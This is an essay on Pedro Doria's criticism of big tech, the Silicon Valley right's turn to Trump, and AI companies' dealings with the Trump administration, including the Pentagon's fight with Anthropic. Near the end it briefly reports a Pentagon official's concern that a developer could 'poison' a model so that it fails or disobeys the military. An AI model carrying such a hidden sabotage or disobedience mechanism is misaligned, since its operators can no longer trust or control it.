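# Pedro Doria on Silicon Valley's power, the tech right and the politics of AI companies

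## Who Pedro Doria is and how he came to write about technology companies' power

Pedro Doria is a Brazilian journalist who covers politics and technology. He co-founded the digital news outlet Meio in 2016 and presents *Ponto de Partida* ("Starting Point"), a weekly video and podcast column on national politics from its channel, Canal Meio. One of his subjects is big tech, the few very large US companies that control search, social media, cloud computing and app stores. He is concerned about what their power does to liberal democracy, meaning elected government under law, with independent courts and individual rights.

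That concern is fairly concrete in Brazil, which emerged from two decades of military dictatorship only in 1985. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right former army captain who praised that dictatorship, won the presidency in 2018 with a campaign that relied heavily on social media and WhatsApp. He lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the left-wing Workers' Party (PT).

### Newsrooms, books and Meio

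Doria came to the subject through newspapers. Brazil Forum's speaker page, *Pedro Doria*, says he led the newsrooms of O Globo and O Estado de S. Paulo (Estadão for short), two of Brazil's main dailies, and writes a weekly column for O Globo and the radio network CBN. His publisher's page, Editora Record's *Pedro Doria*, adds that he led the O Globo team that won the 2012 Prêmio Esso for best contribution to the press, and that he held a Knight fellowship for working journalists at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley. It also lists Estadão among the papers that carry his column. Neither page is dated, so the columns they list may not be current. He was writing for Estadão in June 2021.

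Doria's books are mostly about Brazilian history. *Tenentes* is about the junior officers who rose against the government in the 1920s, when bombs fell on Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. *Fascismo à Brasileira* is about integralism, Brazil's fascist movement of the 1930s, and the rise of the far right. He drew on this history when he first put the case against Facebook, Google and Twitter to their chief executives, and much of that argument is about soldiers.

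Meio began as an email newsletter. Doria told Joseph Lichterman, in an interview for an online journalism course (*Module 4*, 2021), that he and his partner launched it in October 2016, on the Monday after the first round of the municipal elections. It went out at seven each morning with short summaries of the news, links to the newspapers, and quotations from their columnists to give readers some idea of how analysts saw events. Its four sections were politics, life, culture and digital. Doria said the digital section was not really a technology section. It covered changes to WhatsApp, because Brazilians use it for so much, and antitrust cases against big tech. He described himself as "both a political and a tech journalist by trade", and he thought a publication needed a world view behind its choice of topics.

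Meio was a small business. In 2021 it had some 115,000 to 120,000 subscribers, of whom 7 or 8 per cent, or between 8,000 and 10,000 people, paid 10 reais (about two dollars) a month. Advertising supported the free edition, and its strong recovery in the last months of 2020 let Doria hire. The email newsletter reached readers without a social network deciding who saw it, but by then Meio also made a daily show on YouTube, so it depended on Google's platform for part of its audience. In the interview, Doria talked about growth and subscriptions and made no argument about this dependence.

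### What counts as evidence of his views

The evidence for Doria's opinions is what he publishes and broadcasts under his own name. His website also hosts a public wiki of long reading notes, which need more care. The wiki's *Gilded Rage, de Jacob Silverman* summarises an American journalist's book on the technology billionaires' move to the right, and its *The Technological Republic, by Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska* summarises a manifesto by two executives of Palantir, the data and defence contractor. The notes refer to "Pedro" in the third person and to "the vault", the collection of linked files they belong to. Some switch between English and Portuguese, and software may have drafted part of them. They are a fair guide to what he reads, but they don't reliably show whether he agrees with it. For instance, the notes on *Identity*, by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, mention that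 "Pedro" already applies thymos, Fukuyama's Greek term for the desire for recognition, to Brazilian voters. That is a reason to look for the idea in his columns, but the note can't replace a column as evidence. Two other wiki pages have titles that sound like Doria's own essays: "As Ideologias do Vale do Silício — O Marxismo Invertido dos Bilionários" (the ideologies of Silicon Valley, or the billionaires' inverted Marxism) and "A Ideologia do Vale do Silício - Uma Análise" (an analysis of the same ideology). The notes on Karp and Zamiska call the "Análise" an original analysis of six theses, but they name no author for either page. "Original" may mean that Doria wrote it, or only that it does not summarise a book, so neither page can count as his opinion.

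### The letter of June 2021

In 2021, big tech faced complaints about both markets and political violence. On 15 April, the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives voted 24 to 17 to adopt a report of more than 400 pages that accused the companies of buying up or destroying smaller firms. Da Costa (2021), in *Concentração de mercado e influência política*, explained the case to O Globo's readers the next day. The complaint about political violence had become urgent on 6 January, when supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat.

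Doria's Estadão column of 10 June, which appeared in English as *Facebook, Google and Twitter Are Collaborating on a Coup in Brazil* (2021), belongs to the second debate. It is an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Dorsey, then at Twitter, whom Doria addresses as "Zuck, Sundar and Jack". The English headline is harsher than the Portuguese one, in which *colaborando para um golpe* is closer to "contributing to a coup". Doria accuses the three men of not paying attention, not of wanting a coup.

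He starts with the attack on the Capitol, which he explains by saying that digital environments radicalised people and then a president who despised free society worked them up. He then turns to Brazil, where he says history obliges people to imagine the same thing happening. The republic began with a military coup in 1889. Others followed in 1891, 1930, 1937, 1945, 1955 and 1964, and only the 1955 coup failed. He writes that every one of them began when the armed forces stopped enforcing the rule that keeps soldiers out of politics. Two weeks before the column, an active-duty general had appeared on a political platform for the first time since 1985, in support of Bolsonaro, and the army command had done nothing. Bolsonaro, like Trump before him, was telling his followers to expect election fraud, in his case in 2022.

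Doria thought soldiers and police could make a Brazilian 6 January worse than the American one. He feared that generals no longer had full control of their troops, and he took it as known that state governors did not fully control their police. Part of the police might therefore side with the attackers while the army stood by. Twitter and Facebook had shut Trump out only after the American attack, and Doria warned that waiting that long in Brazil could be too late.

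Doria's historical argument is weaker than it looks. His list includes one failed coup but leaves out others, such as the integralists' assault on the presidential palace in 1938. It also leaves out the lieutenants' revolts of the 1920s, the subject of his own *Tenentes*, when military discipline broke down badly but the government survived. Even if every successful coup began with a breach of discipline, such a breach may not usually end in a coup. The general on the platform was a reason for alarm, but we can't judge from the list how much.

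The letter's forecast was mostly right, though. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. The attack followed months of claims that the vote was rigged, and the capital's police failed to hold the crowd back. Doria was wrong on one detail, because he had predicted that a coup, failed or not, would carry the companies' names, and Brazilians call it by its date.

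The fact that the attack happened does not show that the platforms caused it, and the letter contains very little evidence that they did. Doria tells the three executives that they know the weight of their platforms in these events, instead of giving evidence himself. He does not explain how a ranking algorithm, or the sale of advertising, turns a voter into a rioter. He also leaves out WhatsApp, although Facebook owned it and he had told Lichterman only weeks earlier how much it mattered in Brazilian life. The omission matters to his argument because people in private groups pass messages along without any public feed to rank them, and they can keep doing so after a politician's account is banned.

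### Concentration without a market

The letter offers no theory of monopoly. It names three companies but no markets, and it does not discuss advertising revenue, the finances of the press, competition law or platform liability (an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post). It is one of a great many columns Doria has written, so it cannot show what he thought about those subjects elsewhere.

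The letter still makes a political argument about concentration. Near the end, Doria writes that Brazilians have no influence over these executives' decisions, and that they and their children will live with the results. He describes a few people deciding what a foreign country's political movements may do on its main channels of debate, with no vote, court or regulator in that country able to reach them. Market share matters to this only indirectly. Ten medium-sized networks could carry the same lies about voting machines, perhaps with fewer staff to deal with them. But a letter to three men is worth writing only if they control most of those channels, so the argument does assume some concentration.

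Doria never says what he wants done beyond raising the alarm, but his comparison with Trump makes it clear enough that he wants the companies to act against those who threaten the democratic order before they attack it. This is in tension with his complaint, because he is asking executives whom nobody in Brazil elected to use more of the power he objects to their having. His position can be defended as an emergency measure. The election was sixteen months away and he suspected Bolsonaro of planning to reject the result, so he had some reason to think that new legislation would come too late, or that Bolsonaro's allies would write it.

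Doria invokes Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, which holds that an open society may not last if it tolerates everyone, including those who mean to destroy it. He says any democrat would endorse this principle as the ground for banning Trump, but that claim is too quick. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper advised against suppressing intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, and he was writing about what a society may forbid by law. Whether a private company may make the same judgement is a separate question, and committed democrats did object to the ban. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said through her spokesman that she found Twitter's ban on Trump problematic because legislators, not a company's management, should set limits on free speech.

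Doria evidently reads Fukuyama closely. According to the wiki's *Ideological Worldview of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama also regards the platforms' power over speech as a threat to democracy, but he proposes "middleware", a competitive layer of outside services that users would choose for themselves to filter and rank what a platform shows them. The aim is to take the editorial decision away from the platform's owner, whereas Doria, in his letter, leaves it with the owner and asks for a better one. Middleware would take years to build and might let radicalised users pick a filter that suits them, so it would not have helped in 2021. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on who owns the platform.

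### A liberal between two camps

"Liberal" in Brazil often means little more than favouring free markets. Judging by the letter, Doria uses the word in a political sense. He recalls older colleagues whom the dictatorship exiled, jailed and tortured for exercising what he calls the essential political freedoms. He lists these as the freedoms to think, speak, demonstrate, publish and meet for debate, and does not include property.

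By 2026 Doria was speaking as a liberal who thought his camp had no candidate. According to the episode descriptions for his programme *Ponto de Partida* (2026), he complained on 27 April, in "Essa Eleição Vai Ser um Inferno" (this election is going to be hell), that the PT wanted the political centre but had just published a manifesto calling liberals the problem, while the right was promising an amnesty for those who attempted a coup. Four days later he replied to members of his audience who had been demanding "liberal self-criticism". He took the demand as addressed to him, which suggests that he counted himself a liberal.

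Left-wing critics of technology companies tend to start with ownership, whereas Doria's 2021 letter starts with the constitution. Silverman, an American, is a clear example of the left-wing approach. In the wiki's summary of his book, the billionaires around Trump are a class that acts to defend its wealth, and liberal institutions share the blame because they had no convincing economic programme. Doria's letter does not discuss class, and it treats the three executives as people neglecting a duty. A socialist could accept everything it says about Brazilians having no say, but would then ask why three companies own the place where Brazilians argue, which the letter does not address.

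Doria wanted social networks to remove more content, and sooner, while Bolsonaro's followers considered the removals themselves an abuse of power. They too called their cause freedom of expression. Three months after Doria's column, Bolsonaro signed a provisional measure, a decree with immediate force of law, to restrict what social networks could take down. The president of the Senate sent it back within days.

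The letter was based on the belief that its three readers supported elected government and had merely been slow to notice Brazil. That was reasonable in June 2021, when all three companies had recently acted against Trump. Asking company chiefs to pay attention makes much less sense if an owner has taken a side, and Twitter got such an owner when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Musk became the best-known figure of the tech right, the US technology founders and investors who moved to the political right and backed Trump. A critic of big tech who wanted to be heard now had to write to someone other than the owner.

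## How Silicon Valley leaders turned to Trump, 2016 to January 2025

By January 2025 it was hard to see several of the men leading the technology industry as the inattentive democrats in Doria's letter. Some may never have cared much for elected government, in which case a letter like his was never likely to persuade them. Others may have changed their minds, or simply decided to be polite to a president who could hurt them.

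A search found no column or broadcast in which Doria explains why these leaders turned to Trump, nor the text of "As Ideologias do Vale do Silício", an essay of uncertain authorship on the billionaires' "inverted Marxism". The 2021 letter is therefore the closest thing to a statement of his own view to compare with the record of Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen. The three turned to Trump at different times, Thiel in 2016 and Andreessen only in 2024.

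### Thiel and the Trump Tower meeting

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first large outside investor in Facebook, had given up on democracy well before Trump ran for office. In 2009 he wrote in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible". *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death* (Silverman, 2024) presents this as a confession of political disappointment. Thiel largely meant freedom from taxes and the state. He complained that welfare recipients and women, once they voted in large numbers, had made a libertarian majority very unlikely. He later added that he did not want to take away anyone's vote.

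Thiel's essay proposed escaping to cyberspace, outer space or new settlements at sea. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* calls this kind of thinking "an escape doctrine for digital aristocrats". The essay alone can't explain what Thiel did seven years later, because a man who wants to live beyond the reach of governments has no obvious reason to help elect one. But it does show that he did not share the loyalty to elected government that Doria's letter took for granted. He was still on Facebook's board when Doria wrote to Zuckerberg.

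In October 2016, after a recording of Trump boasting about groping women came out, Thiel gave $1.25 million to support him. The Preamble's *Peter Thiel Doesn't Believe in Democracy* credits the donation with helping to shift the story of the campaign. That seems to overstate its effect, because the sum was small for a presidential race and less than two weeks later the FBI director reopened the matter of Hillary Clinton's emails, a much bigger story for voters.

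The donation did buy Thiel standing with Trump. On 14 December 2016 the heads or senior executives of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Tesla and several other companies met the president-elect, whom many of them had not supported, at Trump Tower. According to the summary of *Gilded Rage* on Pedro Doria's wiki, the tone was cordial and Trump credited Thiel with shaping the guest list. Thiel was the only guest who had taken a risk for Trump, and most of the others came because a new government could affect their taxes, their contracts and their engineers' visas.

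Thiel's longest-lasting investment was probably in JD Vance. The two met in 2011, when Vance was a law student at Yale, and Vance joined a firm that Thiel had co-founded in 2015. Thiel then put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate race, which The Preamble calls a record for a single donor. González (2026), in *Peter Thiel, the tech oligarch who believes in the Antichrist*, says Thiel saw Trump's rise before almost anyone else. Yet Thiel lost enthusiasm for Trump. He told the journalist Barton Gellman in 2023 that his vote had been something like a cry for help, and he gave nothing to the 2024 campaign.

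### Musk, from the pandemic to Twitter

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, preferred Clinton in 2016, according to a report mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade*. He attended the Trump Tower meeting and joined Trump's advisory councils, then resigned from them in June 2017 when Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement.

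Musk's quarrel with government became personal in the spring of 2020, when Alameda County in California kept Tesla's factory closed because of Covid-19. He compared the restrictions to house arrest, sued local officials, threatened to move the company and reopened the plant in defiance of the order, and the county gave way. According to the wiki's summary, Silverman concludes that a celebrity with enough capital can make a public authority back down. The episode is weaker evidence that Musk was turning to Trump, since he has said he voted for Joe Biden that November.

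Musk broke with the Democrats later. In August 2021 the White House held an event on electric cars and invited General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, whose workers are unionized, but not Tesla, which made more electric cars than any of them. In May 2022 Musk called the Democrats the "party of division & hate" and said he would vote Republican. By then he had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion.

The motives for that purchase were disputed from the beginning. In 2022, Yoshida asked in *Por que Elon Musk vai gastar 44 bilhões de dólares para comprar* whether Musk meant to protect free speech or wanted an enormous public relations department. According to the wiki's summary, Silverman's book treats the deal as the strategic capture of a media asset, like earlier purchases of newspapers by rich men. But the same summary says that Musk thought he had overpaid and tried to back out, and that Twitter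 had to sue him to make him complete the purchase. If he had been planning to capture American politics, he probably would not have spent the summer trying to get out of the deal.

He restored Trump's Twitter account in November 2022. The following February, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more attention than his own, he reportedly demanded an emergency change to the algorithm. In his letter, Doria blamed the platforms for political violence but did not say how a ranking system could favour anyone. The Super Bowl episode helps explain how, since an owner who can have his own posts pushed up the feed overnight could do the same for a candidate. It is much harder to establish whether this would change many votes.

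### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, the early browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He had endorsed Clinton in 2016. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a defence of techno-optimism, the view that faster technology solves most problems and that restraints on it do harm. The manifesto argues that nearly everything people value comes from growth. Population and natural resources can't supply growth indefinitely, so it has to come from technology, which markets produce best. Slowing technology therefore does great harm to people in the future. Andreessen applies this to AI with little qualification: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

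He then lists the enemies, which include sustainability, tech ethics, "trust and safety" (the companies' own term for content moderation) and the precautionary principle. Andreessen speaks well of the strength of liberal democracies in the manifesto and doesn't attack elections. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Still, most of the items he lists are ways for people outside a company to limit what it does, and he doesn't say which limits he would accept from an elected government.

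The phrase "inverted Marxism" fits this text rather well, whatever the essay of that name argues. Marx thought that changes in production drive history and that a ruling class eventually holds progress back. Andreessen also puts production first, but in his account investors and founders carry progress forward, while regulators, academics and managers hold it back. According to the wiki's summary of *Gilded Rage*, he argues that power lies with this professional and managerial class and that billionaires are not the real elite.

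The comparison between Marx and Andreessen fails when it comes to ideas. Marx held that people's beliefs tend to follow their economic interests. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but he doesn't ask whether his own ideas are related to his interests as an investor, which is the first question a Marxist would ask. Marx also expected classes to disappear eventually, while Andreessen's manifesto describes growth with no end point.

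### Neoreaction, documented and inferred

Critics often trace all this to neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment, a current of thought that would replace democracy with rule by a chief executive. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug. According to Kofman (2025), in *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin*, Yarvin calls the universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thinks they jointly decide what respectable people may believe. He wants to destroy it, abolish democracy and restart the social order under a monarch who runs the country like a company. The British philosopher Nick Land gave the movement the name "Dark Enlightenment" in a long 2012 essay.

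Some of the links to Silicon Valley are documented. Thiel's investment fund and Andreessen Horowitz both invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, and the manifesto takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. The most consequential link is Vance's. In a 2021 interview replayed in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, he named Yarvin and then advised Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, put in "our people" and defy the courts if they objected. Yarvin had been recommending mass firings of civil servants for about a decade.

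*With Trump's Vice President, America's 'New Right' Could Reach the White House*, a Portuguese-language article carried by Watching America, goes further and states that Thiel, Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and the investor David Sacks follow Yarvin and finance him. Investing in someone's software company is a way of financing them, but venture capitalists back many founders whose politics they don't share. Thiel told Gellman that he liked Yarvin's history but doubted his remedy, which he thought would end up looking like Xi's China or Putin's Russia. Thiel may have been playing down an embarrassing friend, but a critic who calls him a follower needs to account for his answer.

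*As Big Techs e o Iluminismo Sombrio* (Miranda Junior and Wilke, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that the big technology companies have helped the Dark Enlightenment become ideologically dominant. This treats a few investors and some very large companies as one group, though the companies' employees still gave mostly to Democrats in 2024. There is good evidence that Vance took a specific proposal from neoreaction and that Andreessen enjoys reading neoreactionary authors. There is much less evidence linking Musk to neoreaction in the period up to the inauguration.

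### The 2024 campaign and the inauguration

A gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. Musk endorsed him within an hour, The New York Review of Books reported. Two days later Trump chose Vance as his running mate, and Andreessen and Horowitz declared their support the day after that. The New York Review counted about a dozen other senior figures from Silicon Valley on Trump's side. Joe Lonsdale, a Thiel associate, and Doug Leone of the venture capital firm Sequoia had each given $1 million to groups supporting Trump, and Leone's colleague Shaun Maguire had given $300,000. Musk went on to spend more than $250 million.

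A dozen people is a small share of the industry's rich, many of whom gave to Kamala Harris. More of its leaders turned to Trump after he won. Zuckerberg, Pichai, Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Google co-founder Sergey Brin all attended the inauguration on 20 January 2025. Eight years earlier, Brin had joined a protest at San Francisco airport against Trump's travel ban, according to *How Democrats alienated Big Tech*, a Vox column copied on QOSHE. Two months after the inauguration, Joana Varon of the digital rights group Coding Rights spoke about the intentions of Silicon Valley's masters at a Heinrich Böll Foundation session in Rio de Janeiro on the rise of the far right, according to Dip, Varon and Caldeira (2025).

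Two of the three men Doria had written to attended the inauguration. The third, Dorsey, had supported Musk's purchase of Twitter and kept his own shares in the company. None of this shows that they had become enemies of democracy. The two who attended had plenty of reasons to do so. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison months before, Meta was about to face an antitrust trial, and a federal judge had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. But Doria's letter had asked executives to stand up to politicians who threaten the democratic order, and these two were honouring a man whom both their companies had suspended after 6 January.

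### Class and wounded pride

*Gilded Rage* gives the most complete account of the turn among the books summarized on Doria's wiki, though its inclusion there doesn't show that he accepts it. Silverman argues that Silicon Valley's leaders form a class, held together by friendships, shared investments and political donations, and that they moved right when they felt limits on their power. Low interest rates had made them very rich in the 2010s. Then, within a few years, they faced staff protests, pandemic rules, higher interest rates and tougher regulators, and they took each as an attack.

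He calls their public style "false populism" because they present themselves as rebels against a corrupt establishment, too rich to be bought, while keeping every advantage the establishment gave them. His best example is the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Sacks, a critic of big government, warned of general catastrophe and called for a rescue, although the immediate losses mainly threatened start-ups and wealthy depositors. Walker (2026), in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, finds the book sharp and thorough, and describes its story as one of libertarian billionaires, cultural grievances and crypto ambitions coming together.

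Class interest doesn't easily explain why some Silicon Valley leaders didn't turn to Trump. Reid Hoffman worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal, made his fortune in the same way and gave heavily to the Democrats. If class interest produced Musk's politics, it should have produced similar politics in Hoffman. Silverman could reply that classes often split into factions, and according to the wiki's summary, he says this of the American elite as a whole. That would reconcile Hoffman's case with the theory, but the theory still couldn't predict who would join which faction.

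Fukuyama's idea of thymos might help here. He distinguishes the wish to be recognised as an equal from megalothymia, the wish to be recognised as superior. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he had suggested that business gives people with megalothymia a fairly harmless outlet in a democracy, and one of his examples was Donald Trump, then a property developer. The wiki's notes on Silverman, which point to another page called "Máquinas de Megalothymia" (machines of megalothymia), describe the billionaires' anger as megalothymia turned into control of platforms and intervention in the state. If the notes are right, business no longer provides that harmless outlet.

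The idea fits Musk, who minded being left out of the White House event and wanted his football post to beat the president's. It also explains why he did things that cost him money, such as insulting Twitter's advertisers and the liberal customers who bought his cars. But it is too easy as a general explanation, because almost anything a proud man does can be attributed to pride. There is nothing in the notes about what would count against it.

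### Conviction, business or Biden

Andreessen gives a simpler reason, a 2024 meeting that he and Horowitz had with Biden administration officials. By his account, the officials said that in a second term they would pick two or three large AI companies, regulate them in the name of national security and classify research if necessary. TNI's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes what the two men then said to each other in the West Wing car park: "Yep, we're for Trump." Andreessen told the story after Trump had won.

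Biden's published policy was milder than that. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to get a licence. In July 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download, which was good news for the small companies Andreessen funds. Officials may have spoken differently in private. But Andreessen's manifesto, with its list of enemies, came out months before the meeting, so the meeting can at most have settled a choice he was already close to making.

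His firm had also invested billions in crypto and was an early backer of Coinbase, an exchange that the Securities and Exchange Commission sued in June 2023. Andreessen and Horowitz openly named crypto enforcement and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains among their reasons for backing Trump. It is hard to separate Andreessen's business interests from his dislike of Biden's regulators, since the regulations he disliked were the ones that affected his investments.

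The writers Jasmine Sun, Kelsey Piper and Noah Smith have made a broader version of this case, arguing that the Democrats drove away socially liberal people with libertarian temperaments by dropping market liberalism and expanding antitrust enforcement. An essay in The Argument, an American magazine, objects that this account treats the tech right as at odds with Trump's populism. The account also does not explain Thiel, who backed Trump while Barack Obama was president and the government was on excellent terms with Silicon Valley.

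Conviction best explains Thiel's support for Trump, because he donated in October 2016, when most people expected Trump to lose, and a man looking only for favours would have kept his money or given it to Clinton. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) extends this explanation to Musk and Andreessen. It argues that all three believe they have superior judgement, which makes them money in venture capital but brings them only disapproval in politics, so they come to despise the liberals who disapprove. *Dark Shadows Under the Ivory Tower* also takes Musk's ideology seriously and describes it as a defence of an elitist order. Musk's record is the most mixed. Tesla's shares rose steeply after the 2024 election, but by November 2026 he was saying that he felt foolish, and Sardi (2026), in *El Silicon Valley apostó todo a Trump y hoy enfrenta la vendetta*, put his spending on Republicans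 at $446 million.

Many on the left would say it is a mistake to focus on these three men's beliefs. FUHEM's *El auge de los tecnotiranos* (2026), the Spanish version of the TNI essay, argues that Silicon Valley backed Trump mostly out of opportunism, appeasement or fear, and that a culture of racial hierarchy, jingoism and utopian ideas about war had made the Valley receptive to him long before. Silverman makes a related argument about military money, which paid for much of the Valley's early growth. On this view, Doria was naive to address the executives in his letter as free agents with a civic duty.

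The history is sound, but the industry also had military contracts under Obama, when it leaned Democratic, so the contracts can't explain why some of its leaders changed sides in 2016 or 2024. They may explain why so few of the others resisted. Critics can also make use of the fear of losing business, because executives who went to the inauguration out of fear of one government may behave better under another, or under a court that can fine them.

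The tech right would answer critics like Doria by saying they have the story backwards. In April 2022 Musk shared a cartoon in which he stands still while the left runs away from him, leaving him on the right. He called Twitter's ban on Trump "morally bad" and said he was buying the company to protect free speech. In Musk's view, a handful of unelected executives endangered a free society by deciding which politicians could speak, and Doria had invited them to do it.

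That objection identifies a real weakness in the letter, but Musk's own conduct has made it harder for him to press. As Twitter's new owner, he had the power that Doria had wanted executives to use against Bolsonaro, and he used it as he liked. In December 2022 he suspended several journalists who had reported on him, and in May 2023 Twitter restricted posts in Turkey at the government's request on the eve of an election.

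## AI companies and the Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models had a lot at stake when Trump returned to office in January 2025. They wanted power stations, chips and few new rules, and some had begun selling to the armed forces. No column or broadcast has been found in which Doria discusses how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI or Palantir dealt with the new administration.

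Doria does cover AI companies' products. On 6 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, his CBN radio column *IA tem emoções?* ("Does AI have emotions?") was about an Anthropic study that maps emotions in AI models. In *Pedro + Cora* on 7 July, Doria and Rónai discussed the optimism of the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI.

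Other Brazilians have made the political charge. In January 2025 IHU Unisinos (2025) published Eugênio Bucci's description of the big technology companies as factories of propaganda and manipulation in the service of authoritarianism. Evangelista, a researcher at the University of Campinas, is more careful. He thinks Meta's decision to loosen moderation and drop outside fact-checkers reflected a worldview that big tech shares, as well as competition from Musk's X.

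A company can side with a government because its leaders share the government's beliefs, because the alliance is profitable, or because it fears the consequences of refusing. These motives are easier to tell apart when circumstances change, since leaders who share the beliefs will accept losses for them, while a company acting out of fear should stop when the threat goes away.

### The AI Action Plan and David Sacks

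Trump chose Sacks as his AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, described Sacks as a member of the "PayPal mafia", the group of early PayPal executives that includes Thiel and Musk. Sacks became the tech right's most direct link to AI policy and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025. The plan proposed faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and more exports of American AI. Under the plan, agencies were also to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money for AI projects.

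Trump launched the plan at an event that *All-In* co-hosted. According to Fortune (2025), several hundred people stood and cheered for Vance, who told them, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

The plan gave the industry much of what it had asked for. OpenAI, for example, had wanted relief from state AI laws. Anthropic, whose politics were different, also welcomed most of the plan but objected to sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Companies could like cheap power and quick permits without sharing Trump's ideology, so their support for the plan is mainly evidence of commercial convenience. Trump still wanted the state to intervene in the industry. On the same day, he signed an order telling federal agencies not to buy models with what he considered "woke" bias.

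### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Scientific American reported that Anthropic barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported other defence work. According to an interview in The New York Times, *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, the military used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing by then.

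The Pentagon promised to use AI lawfully but, Fortune (2026) reported, refused any company limits stricter than the law. That promise didn't settle either of Amodei's objections. He thought the law allowed too much. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

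On 24 February 2026, according to Brookings, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use. Amodei refused. Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

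Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed or disobeyed the military, Fortune reported. That is a reasonable worry about any supplier that can alter its software after delivery, including OpenAI and xAI as much as Anthropic. The military also went on using Claude to help identify targets in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. The Pentagon could reply that it couldn't replace a working system overnight, which would explain the six months but not why it discovered the danger only when negotiations failed. A senior official had told Axios beforehand that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price", which sounds like punishment.

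Amodei also said the conflict was partly due to his refusal to praise Trump or donate to him, according to The Information's *Anthropic CEO Says Refusal to Praise or Donate to Trump* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump group, and NeoFeed had reported on 18 February that the Pentagon regarded Anthropic as "progressive". The disagreement over the two limits was still real, and a donation might only have made the government more patient in negotiations.

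The courts have disagreed about the punishment. A newsletter reposted by Society Speaks (2026) reported in March that a California judge had temporarily blocked the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August a federal court in California found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, and a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

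Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to Bucci's charge, because it gave up government business and risked much more. This doesn't make it an opponent of American military power. Nonzero, an American newsletter, noted that Amodei had become a hero to anti-militarists within a week, but argued that he was the wrong hero for them. His limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and his company's model was helping to pick targets in Iran.

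### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as Hegseth was blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement had safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it allowed all lawful uses, so it relied heavily on the laws that Amodei considered inadequate. Fortune reported that Altman admitted the "optics don't look good". A boycott by users helped Claude overtake ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Within days OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

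OpenAI seems to have acted out of commercial convenience. It took on work that a rival was losing and changed the wording when customers objected. Altman had warned strongly against Trump in 2016, but in January 2025 he stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Altman said that watching Trump more carefully had changed his perspective, which may be true, but the change was also good for business.

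In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. As of March 2026, it was going to supply the Pentagon with a tool for building AI agents for unclassified work, according to The Information's *Microsoft Backs Anthropic’s Lawsuit Against Pentagon* (2026). There is no public sign that anyone forced Google to do either, and the contracts are enough to explain both. The same article also says that Microsoft, a large federal supplier, backed Anthropic in court, which shows that a company could sell to the government and still oppose it.

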